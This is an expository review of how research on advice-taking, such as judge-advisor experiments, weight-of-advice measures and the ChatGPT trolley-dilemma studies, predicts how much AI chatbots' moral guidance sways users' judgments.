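# How the Psychology of Advice-Taking Predicts the Influence of AI Moral Guidance

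## Advice experiments and AI moral guidance

AI moral guidance is advice that an AI system, usually a chatbot, gives a person on a moral question. It can be a verdict on what is right, as when a parent asks whether it is wrong to read a teenager's messages. It can be a recommendation, as when an employee asks what to do about a colleague who pads expense claims. It can also be an evaluation of a past act, as when someone describes staying away from a brother's wedding after a quarrel. A single reply can contain all three, but they are worth distinguishing because a person can agree with a verdict and still ignore the recommendation that came with it.

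Psychologists have studied advice for decades, mostly with human advisors and non-moral questions. In their experiments, an "advisor" gives a recommendation to a "judge", who makes the final decision. These experiments show a good deal about when judges move towards the advice and when they keep their own view. If people respond to AI advisors as they do to human ones, the same findings should predict how much influence AI moral guidance has, and on whom. Experiments with AI advisors have begun to test this.

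### How many people ask

Surveys give the higher figures. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Ipsos poll in which nearly one in five Britons reported turning to AI for personal advice. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 survey of 2,000 UK adults. Among regular users of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), 31% said they used them for personal and emotional support, including talking through problems and asking for help with decisions. Some 38% of those surveyed said they trusted the models for advice on personal relationships. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites consumer surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of users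 regularly ask for personal advice. In that paper's own trial, about three-quarters of the people advised later reported following the advice. All these figures concern personal advice or support, and the share that involves moral advice is unknown.

Companies' conversation logs record what people type rather than what they remember or admit to. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a random sample of a million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. An automatic classifier then picked out the roughly 38,000 conversations (about 6%) in which people asked what they themselves should do, typically in the form "Should I…?". Of these, 27% were about health, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance.

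Ethics was one of the five smaller domains in that classification, so it accounts for at most 11% of the guidance conversations, or less than 1% of all conversations. This probably understates the amount of moral guidance by a wide margin, because Anthropic filed each conversation under its most prominent topic. For example, if a user asked whether it would be wrong to leave a partner who has fallen ill, the classifier would most likely put that moral question under relationships.

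OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT are coarser. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classes 49% of messages as "Asking", which the company reads as a sign that people value the chatbot as an advisor, but the category is far too broad to isolate moral questions. The number of users matters more here. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues) reports that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. If even half a percent of their conversations were about an openly ethical question, a very large number of people would be taking moral advice from one product.

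Surveys count people, while logs count conversations or messages, so the two do not really conflict. Someone who asks a chatbot about one hard decision a month, and otherwise uses it to write emails, counts as a full person in a survey, but the monthly conversation is a very small share of their logged use. Both sources also have other weaknesses. Anthropic notes that Claude's users are not a representative sample of the population. The company also warns, in *Enabling independent research* (2026), that its log-analysis tool is sensitive to how a researcher words the sorting question, and that errors are hard to catch because no one can read the underlying conversations.

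A more basic limit of logs is that they cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, as Anthropic acknowledges. Showing that requires knowing what the person thought before getting the advice.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists have a standard way of finding out. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, introduced the arrangement that most later experiments share, known as the judge-advisor system. It runs as follows:

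1. The judge answers a question alone, for instance how far apart two cities are.
2. The judge sees the advisor's answer to the same question.
3. The judge gives a final answer, and is free to keep the first one, take over the advisor's or settle somewhere in between.

Experimenters sometimes pay the judge extra for an accurate final answer. The first answer makes the design useful because it provides a baseline for measuring any later change in that judge's answer.

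Advice experiments leave out much of the context that surrounds advice in ordinary life. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 articles, more than four-fifths of which used laboratory experiments. In the typical experiment, the advisor is an anonymous peer with whom the judge has no past or future relationship, the whole decision takes minutes, and the judge cannot choose whether to receive advice.

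Researchers measure the movement with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a user rates an act at 20 on a scale from 0 (entirely wrong) to 100 (entirely right), and a chatbot rates it at 80. The user then revises the rating to 38. The user has moved 18 of the 60 points between the two ratings, so the weight of advice is 18/60, or 0.3. It would be 0 if the user had ignored the chatbot and stayed at 20, and 1 if the user had adopted the chatbot's rating.

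The ratio describes movement relative to the distance between the two opinions, so a second user who moves only three points, from 70 to 73, also has a weight of 0.3. A shift of that weight may not change a user's verdict. The first user, at 38, still thinks the act is more wrong than right.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual reasoning for treating 0.3 as low. When two people estimate the same quantity independently and in good faith, averaging their estimates usually gets closer to the truth, so a sensible judge with no reason to favour either estimate would give the advice a weight of 0.5. Judges typically give it less, around 0.3 in much of the older research. Psychologists use the term egocentric discounting for this tendency to give one's own first answer more weight than equally good advice.

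What pushes the weight up or down is the main business of the field. Bonaccio and Dalal (2006), in *Advice taking and decision-making*, brought the early findings together in a framework of inputs, process and output. As Bailey and colleagues set it out, the inputs include:

- the judge's opinion before the advice, and how confident the judge is in it;
- what the judge knows about the advisor;
- the type of task;
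- the setting, such as the number of advisors, whether the advice is optional or imposed, and whether there is money for accuracy.

The process is the interaction between judge and advisor, which can range from meeting in person to complete anonymity. The outputs are the weight of advice and the judge's accuracy and confidence afterwards.

Most of the framework fits a chatbot user easily. The judge may have half decided already, the advisor is a machine with some reputation for knowing things, the task is a moral one, and the setting is private and available at any hour. The difficult part is the process, which Bailey and colleagues left out of their analysis because most of the experiments they pooled involved anonymous interactions. The older research is therefore least informative about the part that a chatbot changes most, since its user can object, add details and ask again.

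### Two kinds of dilemma and two kinds of advice

The moral questions in this research are mostly of two kinds. One is the sacrificial dilemma, in which harming one person would save several. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) uses the bridge version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path, which will kill the stranger. Most people judge that it is not right to push.

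An everyday moral dilemma is an ordinary conflict between self-interest and what one owes to others, such as when someone who has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday is offered a well-paid day's work. In an experiment by Maier and colleagues on this sort of conflict, participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would keep and how much they would give to a malaria charity. Everyday dilemmas differ from trolley problems in ways that could matter for advice. Hardly anyone has faced a runaway trolley, but most people have broken a promise and have settled habits and ready excuses for such cases.

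Advice on either kind of dilemma can rest on different moral grounds. Rule-based, or deontological, advice forbids certain acts whatever the result. In the bridge dilemma, this means not pushing the person, because it is wrong to use someone merely as a means to save others. Outcome-based advice, of which utilitarian advice is the best-known form, recommends the choice with the best total result. Here that means pushing the person, because five deaths are worse than one. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl showed participants answers from ChatGPT that argued for or against the sacrifice.

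The same division exists in everyday cases, where it is easier to miss. A rule-based advisor would tell the person with the Saturday promise to keep it, because a promise binds even when it becomes expensive. An outcome-based advisor might suggest taking the work and using part of the pay to hire movers, if that leaves both friends better off. Outcome-based advice is not necessarily selfish, since an advisor who looked only at total results in the £97 experiment could well recommend giving everything away.

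### Why the older findings may not carry over

Most judge-advisor experiments use questions with correct answers. Schultze and Chen (2025), in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, list the usual ones: the calories in a dish, the date of a historical event, and the distance between two cities. Such questions are convenient because the experimenters know the true values, the participants need no training, and the answers are numbers that fit the formula. Krügel and colleagues point out that research on matters of judgment or taste is rare by comparison. Evidence on moral judgment is even scarcer.

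Even if some moral answers are better than others, experimenters have no list of right answers that everyone would accept for scoring, so several parts of the standard method stop working. In a study of distance estimates, experimenters can show that judges who give too little weight to advice end up, on average, further from the truth. But if a user moves only 0.3 of the way towards a chatbot's moral rating, that ratio can't show whether the user is stubborn or prudent. The case for averaging is also weaker, because it depends on two estimates erring independently around a true value, and because some moral choices, such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge, have no halfway option.

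Studies of moral advice also have no direct equivalent of paying participants for accuracy. Maier and colleagues made their donation decision real by carrying out the split the winner chose, which gave participants a reason to take the choice seriously but did not reward them for getting it right.

It is not obvious whether people would rely more or less on advice when a question has no verifiably correct answer. Bailey and colleagues give two opposing arguments about subjective questions. If consensus settles a matter of opinion, another person's view is evidence about the answer, and people who feel unsure would rely on it more. But people take advice largely to be accurate, so advice has less to offer when there is no accuracy to gain. The study's pooled results favour the first argument, though only for advisors whom the experimenters had described in neutral terms. This is only suggestive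 for moral advice, because the study's "subjective and uncertain" category included sales forecasts for coffee and ratings of physicians, neither of which involves deciding what one owes to another person.

Morality gives people additional reasons both to resist and to accept a machine's advice. Krügel and colleagues observe that morality, more than any other domain, seems reserved for human reasoning, which should make people resist a machine's view. They also note that dilemmas are hard, and that people may welcome any advice that relieves them of the burden of deciding. Both effects are plausible, and the older experiments on calories and distances cannot show which one prevails.

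The advice also differs. The laboratory judge gets a number without asking for it, whereas the chatbot user has sought help, which probably makes them more receptive, and gets paragraphs of facts, reasons and reassurance that may not include a clear recommendation. In the live chats that Maier and colleagues recorded, the chatbot wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with about 65 for a human advisor, and suggested a specific sum to donate in 64% of conversations. In the other 36%, there is no value to enter in the formula for the advice, even if the conversation greatly changed the judge's view.

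## Measuring how far advice moves a moral judgment

The weight of advice suits studies that collect ratings, but many studies of moral advice ask for a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge. Researchers therefore use several measures of influence, and the same advice can look weak or strong depending on the measure.

### Ratings and yes-or-no choices

When participants give ratings, a researcher can compare each person's answers before and after the advice and report either the average shift in points or the weight of advice. The nearest equivalent for choices is the switch rate, the share of people who drop their first answer and adopt the advisor's. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes the switch rate as one of the usual measures in research on AI-assisted decisions. It is most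 informative when it covers only people whose first answer differed from the advice, because the others already agreed with the advisor.

Suppose 40 of 100 users approve of an act, and a chatbot then tells all 100 that the act is fine. If 15 of the 60 who disapproved change their minds, the switch rate is 25%, and approval rises by 15 points to 55%. A researcher who only counted how many people agreed with the chatbot afterward would also get 55%, but 40 of those 55 people agreed before reading the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues object to plain agreement scores for this reason.

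Asking twice has drawbacks. People who have just committed to an answer may defend it, and some people change their answers for reasons unrelated to advice. In an experiment on judging colours, reported in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) dealt with the second problem by giving no recommendation on a fifth of the trials and simply asking the participant to answer again.

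Moral studies need comparisons of this kind too. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgment after reading counterarguments from a language model. No group read counterarguments from a human, so we can't tell whether the source mattered. In *What Should (A)I Do?*, a doctoral dissertation with four experiments, Wolff (2026) had people decide, read advice from an AI system or a human, and decide again. Their decisions became much less stable when the advice opposed their first choice, to a similar degree with both advisors.

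Another design does not ask participants for an answer before they receive advice. The researcher randomly splits them into two groups, gives the groups opposite advice, and compares their final answers. Because the assignment is random, a large gap between the groups can be attributed to the advice. However, the researcher cannot tell which individuals the advice influenced.

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used both approaches in a study of pension choices rather than moral judgments. They asked 400 South Korean employees to spread a hypothetical pension balance over eleven products, then showed each of them one of two AI-generated portfolios, one aggressive and one conservative. On a scale from 0 (the conservative recommendation) to 1 (the aggressive one), the two groups' final portfolios differed by about 0.37 on average. In the individual records, 81%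 of participants revised their portfolios, and nearly all of those moved towards the advice, covering about half the distance. Four-fifths of people moving halfway would produce a difference of roughly 0.4, so the two methods agree well, but only the individual records show that almost a fifth of participants did not move at all.

### Ignoring, averaging and copying

The same problem affects the average weight of 0.3 in the older research. It could come from judges who typically move about a third of the way toward the advice, or from judges who ignore it 70% of the time and copy it the other 30%. Love and colleagues recount that Soll and Larrick pointed this out in 2009. When Soll and Larrick plotted individual weights instead of averaging them, they found peaks at 0, around 0.5 and at 1.

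Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, turned this observation into a two-stage model. The judge first makes a quick choice between declining the advice, adopting it and compromising. Only a judge who compromises then makes the more effortful decision of how far to move. The many weights of exactly 0 pull the average down, so what looks like egocentric discounting may reflect some judges' refusal to use the advice more than a general reluctance to move far.

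Splitting the process this way can also show at which stage a difference between advisors arises. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed an experiment in which people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from other people. The difference arose in the first stage. People were more likely to adopt the algorithm's answer outright, but those who compromised moved no further towards it than towards another person's answer. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) reports a similar pattern. The advisor's label affected how often participants changed their answers, but those who did change them behaved much the same under either label.

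A 2026 meta-analysis of 49 judge-advisor datasets, with more than 100,000 observations, found that compromise was the most frequent response to advice and that full adoption was fairly rare. The mix of responses varied widely between studies and between people, and in some studies judges declined advice more often than they compromised.

Some of the peaks at 0 and 1 may be artefacts, because researchers commonly "truncate" the weights, counting anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. In the experiment by Love and colleagues, 89 people used a slider to estimate how much of a display was blue or orange, and 26% of their weights fell outside this range. Truncation moved those weights to 0 and 1, producing peaks that were almost absent from the raw data. Soll and Larrick had only 4.6% of their weights out of range, so their peaks were probably mostly real. Most of Love and colleagues'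 participants seemed to average, but they were making the same kind of judgment repeatedly, with feedback each time, which could well have settled them into one strategy.

Whether people copy advice or average it with their own view matters more for moral advice than for colour estimates. For example, a group of people might each rate a cruel act at 10 out of 100 for rightness, while a chatbot rates it at 90. If everyone gives the advice a weight of 0.3, they all move to 34 and still think the act is wrong. If 30% of them copy the chatbot and the rest ignore it, the average is also 34, but that 30% now think the act is almost entirely right.

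### The ChatGPT trolley experiment

The best-known experiment on AI moral advice collected participants' choices and gave different groups opposite advice. For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) first asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this on December 14, 2022, two weeks after its release, using several wordings and starting a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and the researchers kept three answers on each side.

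A week later they recruited 1,851 US residents for a five-minute online study that paid $1.25. Each participant read about either the bridge dilemma or the "switch" dilemma, in which a person can divert the trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. Before judging, participants saw one of the six answers. In half the conditions, the researchers attributed the answer to ChatGPT and explained that this was an AI chatbot built with deep learning to imitate human conversation. In the other half, they attributed the same words to "a moral advisor" without mentioning ChatGPT. Two dilemmas, two directions of advice, two sources and three versions of each answer made 24 conditions.

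At the end, participants had to identify who had advised them and what the advice had been. The analysis covers only the 767 people (41%) who got both right.

The advice had a large effect in the bridge dilemma. In their follow-up paper, Krügel and colleagues report that when participants knew the advice came from ChatGPT, 63% approved of pushing the stranger after advice in favour and 25% after advice against. With the "moral advisor", the figures were 72% and 17%. Advice in favour from ChatGPT was enough to reverse the usual majority against pushing. Advice also moved judgments in the switch dilemma, though the statistical evidence was weaker.

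These percentages come from small groups, with about 96 people for each combination of dilemma, source and direction if the 767 participants were divided evenly. At that size, the 38-point gap for ChatGPT has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. The difference between the two sources in the bridge dilemma just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054), which is too close to conclude that they were equally influential.

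Krügel and colleagues repeated the bridge part in May 2023 with two of the original answers, mainly to test whether the arguments in them mattered. When the advice included its argument and was attributed to ChatGPT, approval was 70% after advice in favor and 27% after advice against. When it was attributed to the moral advisor, the figures were 75% and 18%. The original result therefore held up beyond one small sample.

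#### Did people know they had been influenced?

In the 2023 study, Krügel and colleagues also asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said they would. Participants expected that only 67% of others would have done so. The researchers conclude that people underestimate how much ChatGPT influences them.

If people judged the advice's influence on them correctly, we would expect about 80% to say it had not changed their answer. Advice cannot change the answer of someone who would have given the recommended answer anyway. In the bridge dilemma, the two groups that received opposite advice from ChatGPT differed by 38 percentage points. Averaged over both groups, this means the advice changed the answers of about 19% of people. The same calculation gives about 28% for the moral advisor. Since the effects in the switch dilemma were probably smaller,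 it looks reasonable that 20% of participants reported a change.

Better evidence comes from who admitted being influenced. The researchers reconstructed the judgment each person claimed they would have made alone. If the people who admitted being influenced were the ones who actually had been, these hypothetical judgments would have been the same whichever advice people had read. They still differed strongly between the groups, and in three of the four comparisons the effect of the advice did not shrink. Participants seem to have had a fair idea of how often advice changes minds, but little idea of whether it had changed their own.

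### The adoption share

A simple model helps interpret the gap between two groups given opposite advice. When ChatGPT advised people on the bridge dilemma, 25% of those advised against pushing still approved of it, and 37% of those advised in favour still disapproved. If nobody deliberately does the opposite of what an advisor recommends, that leaves 38% who would follow the advice in either direction. This is the adoption share, the fraction of people who adopt the advised option whatever they would have chosen alone.

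To write the model down, let w be the adoption share. The other 1 − w ignore the advice and approve at the baseline rate p, which is the rate in the absence of any advice. Then:

approval after advice for = w + (1 − w)p

approval after advice against = (1 − w)p

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves w, so the gap between the groups equals the adoption share. This gap is 0.63 − 0.25 = 0.38 for ChatGPT and 0.72 − 0.17 = 0.55 for the moral advisor. The second line then gives the baseline, p, which is 0.25/0.62, or about 0.40, for ChatGPT and 0.17/0.45, or about 0.38, for the moral advisor. The same calculation works for the repeat experiment.

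| Experiment and named source | Approved after advice for | Approved after advice against | Adoption share (w) | Implied baseline (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022, ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| December 2022, moral advisor | 72% | 17% | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| May 2023, ChatGPT | 70% | 27% | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| May 2023, moral advisor | 75% | 18% | 0.57 | 0.42 |

Random assignment should make the two baselines within each experiment match, and they nearly do. They are also below one half, which fits that usual majority. Both results are mildly encouraging, but with groups this small they test the model only weakly.

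A proper test needs a group that gets no advice, and this experiment had none. *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), an earlier version of the same paper, reproduces the questionnaire, and all 24 versions of the judgment screen contain advice. Nobody therefore knows what the 38 followers would have done alone. The model rests on the assumption that they would have split like everyone else, about 40 to 60. If all of them would have disapproved of pushing, the baseline was 25%, and the advice against pushing changed nobody's mind. The baseline was 63% if all of them would have approved, in which case the advice in favour had no effect. The gap between the two advice groups is 38 points in every case.

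With a no-advice group, a researcher could calculate the adoption share separately for each direction and check whether the two match. Suppose 40% of that group approved of pushing. Advice in favour would then have raised approval by 23 of a possible 60 points, and advice against would have lowered it by 15 of a possible 40. Both shares would be about 0.38, and the model would hold. If only 30% approved, the shares would be 0.47 and 0.17, and a single adoption share would be a misleading average of a strong effect and a weak one.

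Experiments with a control group suggest that advice often has uneven effects. In Wolff's first experiment, which covered nine sacrificial dilemmas, rule-based advice reliably increased rule-based choices compared with the control group, while outcome-based advice had little effect. But in the bridge dilemma, ChatGPT's outcome-based advice raised approval by at least 13 points if the baseline was below 50%. The dilemmas and the wording of the advice differed, and either could explain the discrepancy.

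*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) compared people who had interacted with a rule-based or an outcome-based language model with a control group, and scored their rule-based and outcome-based inclinations separately. The rule-based model raised people's rule-based scores by 0.77 standard deviations and lowered their outcome-based scores by 0.75. The outcome-based model raised outcome-based scores by 0.67 but barely changed rule-based scores. People can therefore become more sympathetic to outcomes without becoming less attached to rules. A yes-or-no question about pushing a stranger cannot detect this because it puts both inclinations on a single scale.

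A control group can also help researchers design the advice. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) used one to find the typical answers to 18 moral dilemmas, so that most of the answers it showed the experimental groups would contradict their own views. This leaves people plenty of room to move toward the advice, but the results then describe the influence of advice that people disagree with, which may be unusual in ordinary chatbot use.

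Even adding a no-advice group would not show whether anyone simply copies the advice. Suppose each person has a private leaning from 0 to 100 and approves of pushing if it is above 50. A person at 40 who reads advice worth 80 and gives it a weight of 0.3 moves to 52 and now approves. If enough people start near the middle, shifts this small could produce the whole 38-point gap without anyone handing the decision over to ChatGPT. The adoption share is a useful summary of how many answers depend on the advice, but it does not show how people reach them. For the same reason, an adoption share of 0.38 cannot be compared directly with a weight of advice of 0.3.

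### Problems with the measurements

The most serious weakness of the 2023 experiment is that it excluded 59% of participants after they had read the advice. Random assignment makes groups comparable when everyone stays in, but this experiment kept only people who could recall the advice, and people who pay no attention to advice are unlikely to follow it. The recall checks may also have removed people who resisted the advice, because someone who read advice against pushing but approved of pushing anyway might later misremember the advice as favourable. Either process would make the remaining participants look more easily influenced than the full sample.

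If the excluded 59% were not influenced at all, and were equally common in every group, the adoption share for everyone recruited would be about 0.16 (0.41 × 0.38) for ChatGPT and about 0.23 for the moral advisor. These are pessimistic figures, not best estimates. The researchers registered the exclusion rule in advance, so they did not choose it to improve the result, but registering it does not make the groups comparable again. The repeat experiment used the same rule, so it cannot show whether the exclusions distorted the result.

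The exclusion can also be defended, because someone who asks a chatbot about their own problem will normally read the reply and know where it came from. The attentive 41% may therefore resemble real users more closely than the rest do. An attention check before the advice would have identified such people without distorting the comparison.

Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find. A short survey that shows a moral argument and then immediately asks for a moral judgment gives a fairly strong hint. Some people will go along with it to be helpful, or because they take the advice as part of the instructions. Asking the same question before and after the advice probably makes this worse, since people may think they are expected to change their answer. Participants who see only one piece of advice can't tell that sources are being compared, but they can still guess that the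 advice is meant to influence them. Such guessing would inflate the gap for both ChatGPT and the moral advisor, so it casts more doubt on the absolute size of the effect than on the difference between the sources.

Another problem is that participants all read fixed transcripts. They had not asked the question, could not reply, and saw advice that ChatGPT soon stopped giving. Krügel and colleagues note that by the time of their follow-up, ChatGPT recognised the trolley dilemma and no longer took sides. Later models do give verdicts, but the verdict can depend on how the question is phrased. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, favoured the outcome-based answer 99% of the time when asked "Is it morally permissible…?" but often refused to answer when asked "Should I…?". The 2022 transcripts are therefore a poor guide to the advice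 people now receive, although studies that used them can still show how people respond to a clear recommendation. Maier and colleagues avoided the problem by using live chats, and they included a group that received no advice.

#### When the formula fails

Ratings avoid some of these difficulties, but the weight of advice can't be calculated when the advice equals the judge's first answer, because the formula then divides by zero. A judge who keeps that answer may be ignoring the advisor or following them completely, and there is no way to calculate which. Researchers usually drop these cases, which are rare in estimation tasks. They made up 2.33% of answers in *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how patients with schizophrenia take advice, and 0.67% in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*.

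Cases in which the advice matches the person's initial judgment would be far more common with a chatbot that rates acts on a seven-point scale and tends to side with its users. Dropping these cases would leave only the conversations in which the chatbot disagreed, so the analysis would miss any effect of agreement, such as making people surer of themselves.

Advice that nearly matches the first rating can also distort the weight. If a user's first rating is 60, the advice is 62 and the final rating is 65, the weight is 2.5, even though the rating moved only five points. How researchers handle such cases can change the result. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a weight fitted to the pooled data was 0.55 for a personal AI advisor. The more familiar average was 0.41, after the researchers excluded cases where the advice was less than five units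 from the first estimate and truncated the remaining weights. Differences of about 0.1 between studies may therefore reflect data processing more than differences in how people respond to advice.

#### Scoring overreliance without an answer key

None of these measures shows whether people follow moral advice too much. Researchers studying AI assistance usually measure this with an "overreliance" score, which counts how often people accept wrong outputs. That score requires agreed correct answers, which moral questions lack, so Ibrahim and colleagues suggest looking at outcomes instead, such as whether users achieved their goals and how they fared days or weeks later.

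Following up with only the user works better for career advice than for moral advice. If a user wants permission to break a promise to help a friend move house, gets it and feels fine a week later, they have achieved their goal. But the friend, who had to move alone, might not call that a success. The follow-up would miss the effect on the friend, which is what made the question a moral one.

Giving two groups opposite recommendations on the same case can show that advice misled some people, even when nobody can say which recommendation is wrong. The two recommendations cannot both be right, so if 38% of people follow whichever answer ChatGPT recommends, the advice has led some people in one of the groups to the wrong answer.

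## How much weight people give advice on moral questions

The best available baseline for predicting how people weigh moral advice is a meta-analysis of advice in general by Bailey and colleagues, which pooled 346 results from 129 datasets with 17,296 people. On average, judges gave advice a weight of 0.39. That is higher than the 0.3 typical of older research, but below the 0.5 that would give advice and the judge's own opinion equal weight.

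The weight people gave advice depended most clearly on how the experimenters described the advisor. The weight was 0.37 when the description was neutral, such as "another participant". It rose to 0.48 when the description suggested good advice, for instance from an expert, but fell only to 0.32 when it suggested poor advice, for instance from a novice. The judges' age and gender made no detectable difference, and neither did how individualistic their country was.

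The average of 0.39 is probably a little too high. Truncation raises it by counting any move away from the advice as 0. Bailey and colleagues also found statistical signs that studies with low weights are missing from the literature. The weight varied widely across datasets, from 0.16 for estimates of life expectancy in different countries to 0.71 for a question about buying a car.

None of these experiments involved a modern chatbot. Bailey and colleagues searched the databases in February 2020 and made their last additions a year later, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They also covered only numerical estimates, whereas in most experiments on moral advice people choose between two options.

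### Why people discount advice

Psychologists disagree about why people favour their own answers, and their explanations have different implications for moral questions.

One explanation for why people discount advice is that they know the reasons for their own answer but see only the advisor's number. In support, Bailey and colleagues cite evidence that people take more advice when they know little about a subject or find the question hard, which is when they have few reasons of their own. If this explanation is right, we should expect people to give more weight to a chatbot that sets out its arguments than to an advisor who gives only a number.

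Trouche and colleagues (2018) cast doubt on the idea that people favour their own answers over advice because they know the reasons for their own. The researchers secretly swapped the answers, so that participants saw their original answer presented as advice and someone else's presented as their own. Participants still favoured the answer they believed was theirs, even though any reasons they had started with supported the other one.

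Another account fits that result better, namely that people favour an answer because it is theirs. They like to think well of their own judgment and want to decide for themselves, and taking advice means conceding that someone else may know better.

Caution towards strangers could also explain why people discount advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger argued in 2000 that people give more weight to the harm from bad advice than to the benefit from good advice, so they treat an unknown advisor much like a poor one. The weights of 0.32 and 0.37 fit this well, because they are so close that Bailey and colleagues treat the two kinds of advisor as equivalent. Caution might matter less with a chatbot that someone uses every day, because it is familiar.

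### Two opposed predictions for moral questions

Moral questions are often hard, and nobody can look up the answer, which should make people give advice more weight. Someone who cannot decide whether to report a colleague has few settled reasons of their own to weigh against an advisor's.

Other features of moral questions should lower the weight people give advice. People hold some views as moral convictions, meaning that they see the matter as one of right and wrong rather than preference, and giving up such a view can feel like a betrayal. Most people also consider themselves more moral than the average person. If people discount advice because they think well of their own judgment, they should discount moral advice more than advice about distances or calories.

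#### Opinions and facts

Bailey and colleagues' data seem to support the first prediction. When the experimenters described the advisor neutrally, judges gave advice a weight of 0.55 on "subjective and uncertain" questions and 0.35 on questions with one correct answer. But the two figures come from different studies with different participants, and some of the high weights, from 0.51 to 0.68, come from the coffee sales forecasts. A sales forecast has a correct answer that nobody knows yet, so these weights are poor evidence about questions of opinion.

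Experiments that asked the same people both kinds of question suggest the opposite. Van Swol found that people took more advice on maths problems than on how much they would like a film. In *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, Phillips, Weidemann and colleagues (2025) made a tighter comparison. They showed 177 people in Australia the same 24 faces twice, and asked them to estimate each face's age in one round and its trustworthiness in the other. After each answer, participants saw advice that was the average answer of an earlier group, but they were not told its source. They gave this advice a weight of 0.54 for age and 0.39 for trustworthiness.

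Difficulty cannot explain why participants gave less weight to advice about trustworthiness than about age, because they rated trustworthiness as harder to judge. Within each task, people who found it harder did give more weight to the advice, as the first prediction implies. Yet participants were more confident in their answers about trustworthiness, where nobody could prove them wrong. Moral judgment may well be similar, since people can find a dilemma hard and still feel sure of their answer. Phillips and colleagues suggest that people's motives differ between the two tasks, since only an answer about age can become more accurate.

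The first of Wolff's four experiments offers a more direct test than judgments of strangers' faces, because it included both moral dilemmas and choices with no moral content. The 1,168 participants, mostly German university students, faced nine choices. Three were non-moral, such as whether to take a train or a bus. Three were moral dilemmas of medium difficulty, and three were high-conflict dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice someone in a lifeboat. Some participants received no advice. The rest received advice that ChatGPT wrote and Wolff attributed to either an AI system or a human moral expert.

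Participants chose the option the AI recommended 55% of the time and the option the human recommended 54%. The rate for the AI was 56% for the train-or-bus question, 54% for a question about a scenic route, and between 52% and 59% for the six moral dilemmas. The rates for the medium-conflict and high-conflict dilemmas did not differ reliably from those for the non-moral choices. The features of moral questions that increase the weight people give advice may cancel out those that reduce it, or neither may matter much in a short online survey about imaginary cases.

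#### Moral conviction

There is better evidence that moral conviction about a particular issue makes people harder to influence on it. In *Opposing torture*, Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012) exposed opponents of torture to a majority that supported it. The stronger the opponents' moral conviction, the less they yielded.

Experiments on moral advice mostly avoid issues on which people hold firm views. Wolff chose dilemmas on which opinion was fairly evenly split, and left out vaccination and war because participants might feel strongly about them. One of the nine choices in the first experiment was excluded from the analysis because more than 90% of people gave the same answer. These decisions were sensible, since advice cannot show much effect where almost everyone agrees. But they limit the results to questions on which people have no firm position, and a chatbot would probably have less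 influence on someone's view of torture or abortion.

Caring about morality in general does not have the same effect as conviction on one issue. Wolff measured "moral identity", or how central being moral is to someone's self-image. People who scored higher never followed advice less. In the second experiment, each extra point on the five-point scale raised the odds of following advice by about 19%. This is evidence against the idea that people who think of themselves as moral resist moral advice, although the scale did not ask whether they thought themselves more moral than others. Conscientious people may be more willing to listen to advice.

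### Rule-based and outcome-based advice

How much weight people give moral advice may depend as much on which option it favours as on the question. Bostyn and Roets (2017), in *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, gave people trolley-type dilemmas with invented figures showing that most earlier participants had favoured either the rule-based or the outcome-based option. In two studies, people conformed strongly to rule-based majorities but very little to outcome-based ones.

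Bostyn and Roets explain this through reputation. People choose whom to cooperate with, and someone who refuses to harm others looks like a safer partner than someone who will harm one person whenever doing so would save more. According to *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, people who reason from consequences tend to be seen as untrustworthy and lacking in empathy. People therefore risk their reputation if they go along with an outcome-based majority, but look good if they go along with a rule-based one.

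This explanation concerns what people are willing to say, which may differ from what they believe. *Moral conformity in a digital world* makes the usual distinction between conforming to win approval and conforming because one thinks the group knows better. The group has changed people's minds only in the second case. Bostyn and Roets could not separate these motives because they recorded answers only after participants had seen the majority's view.

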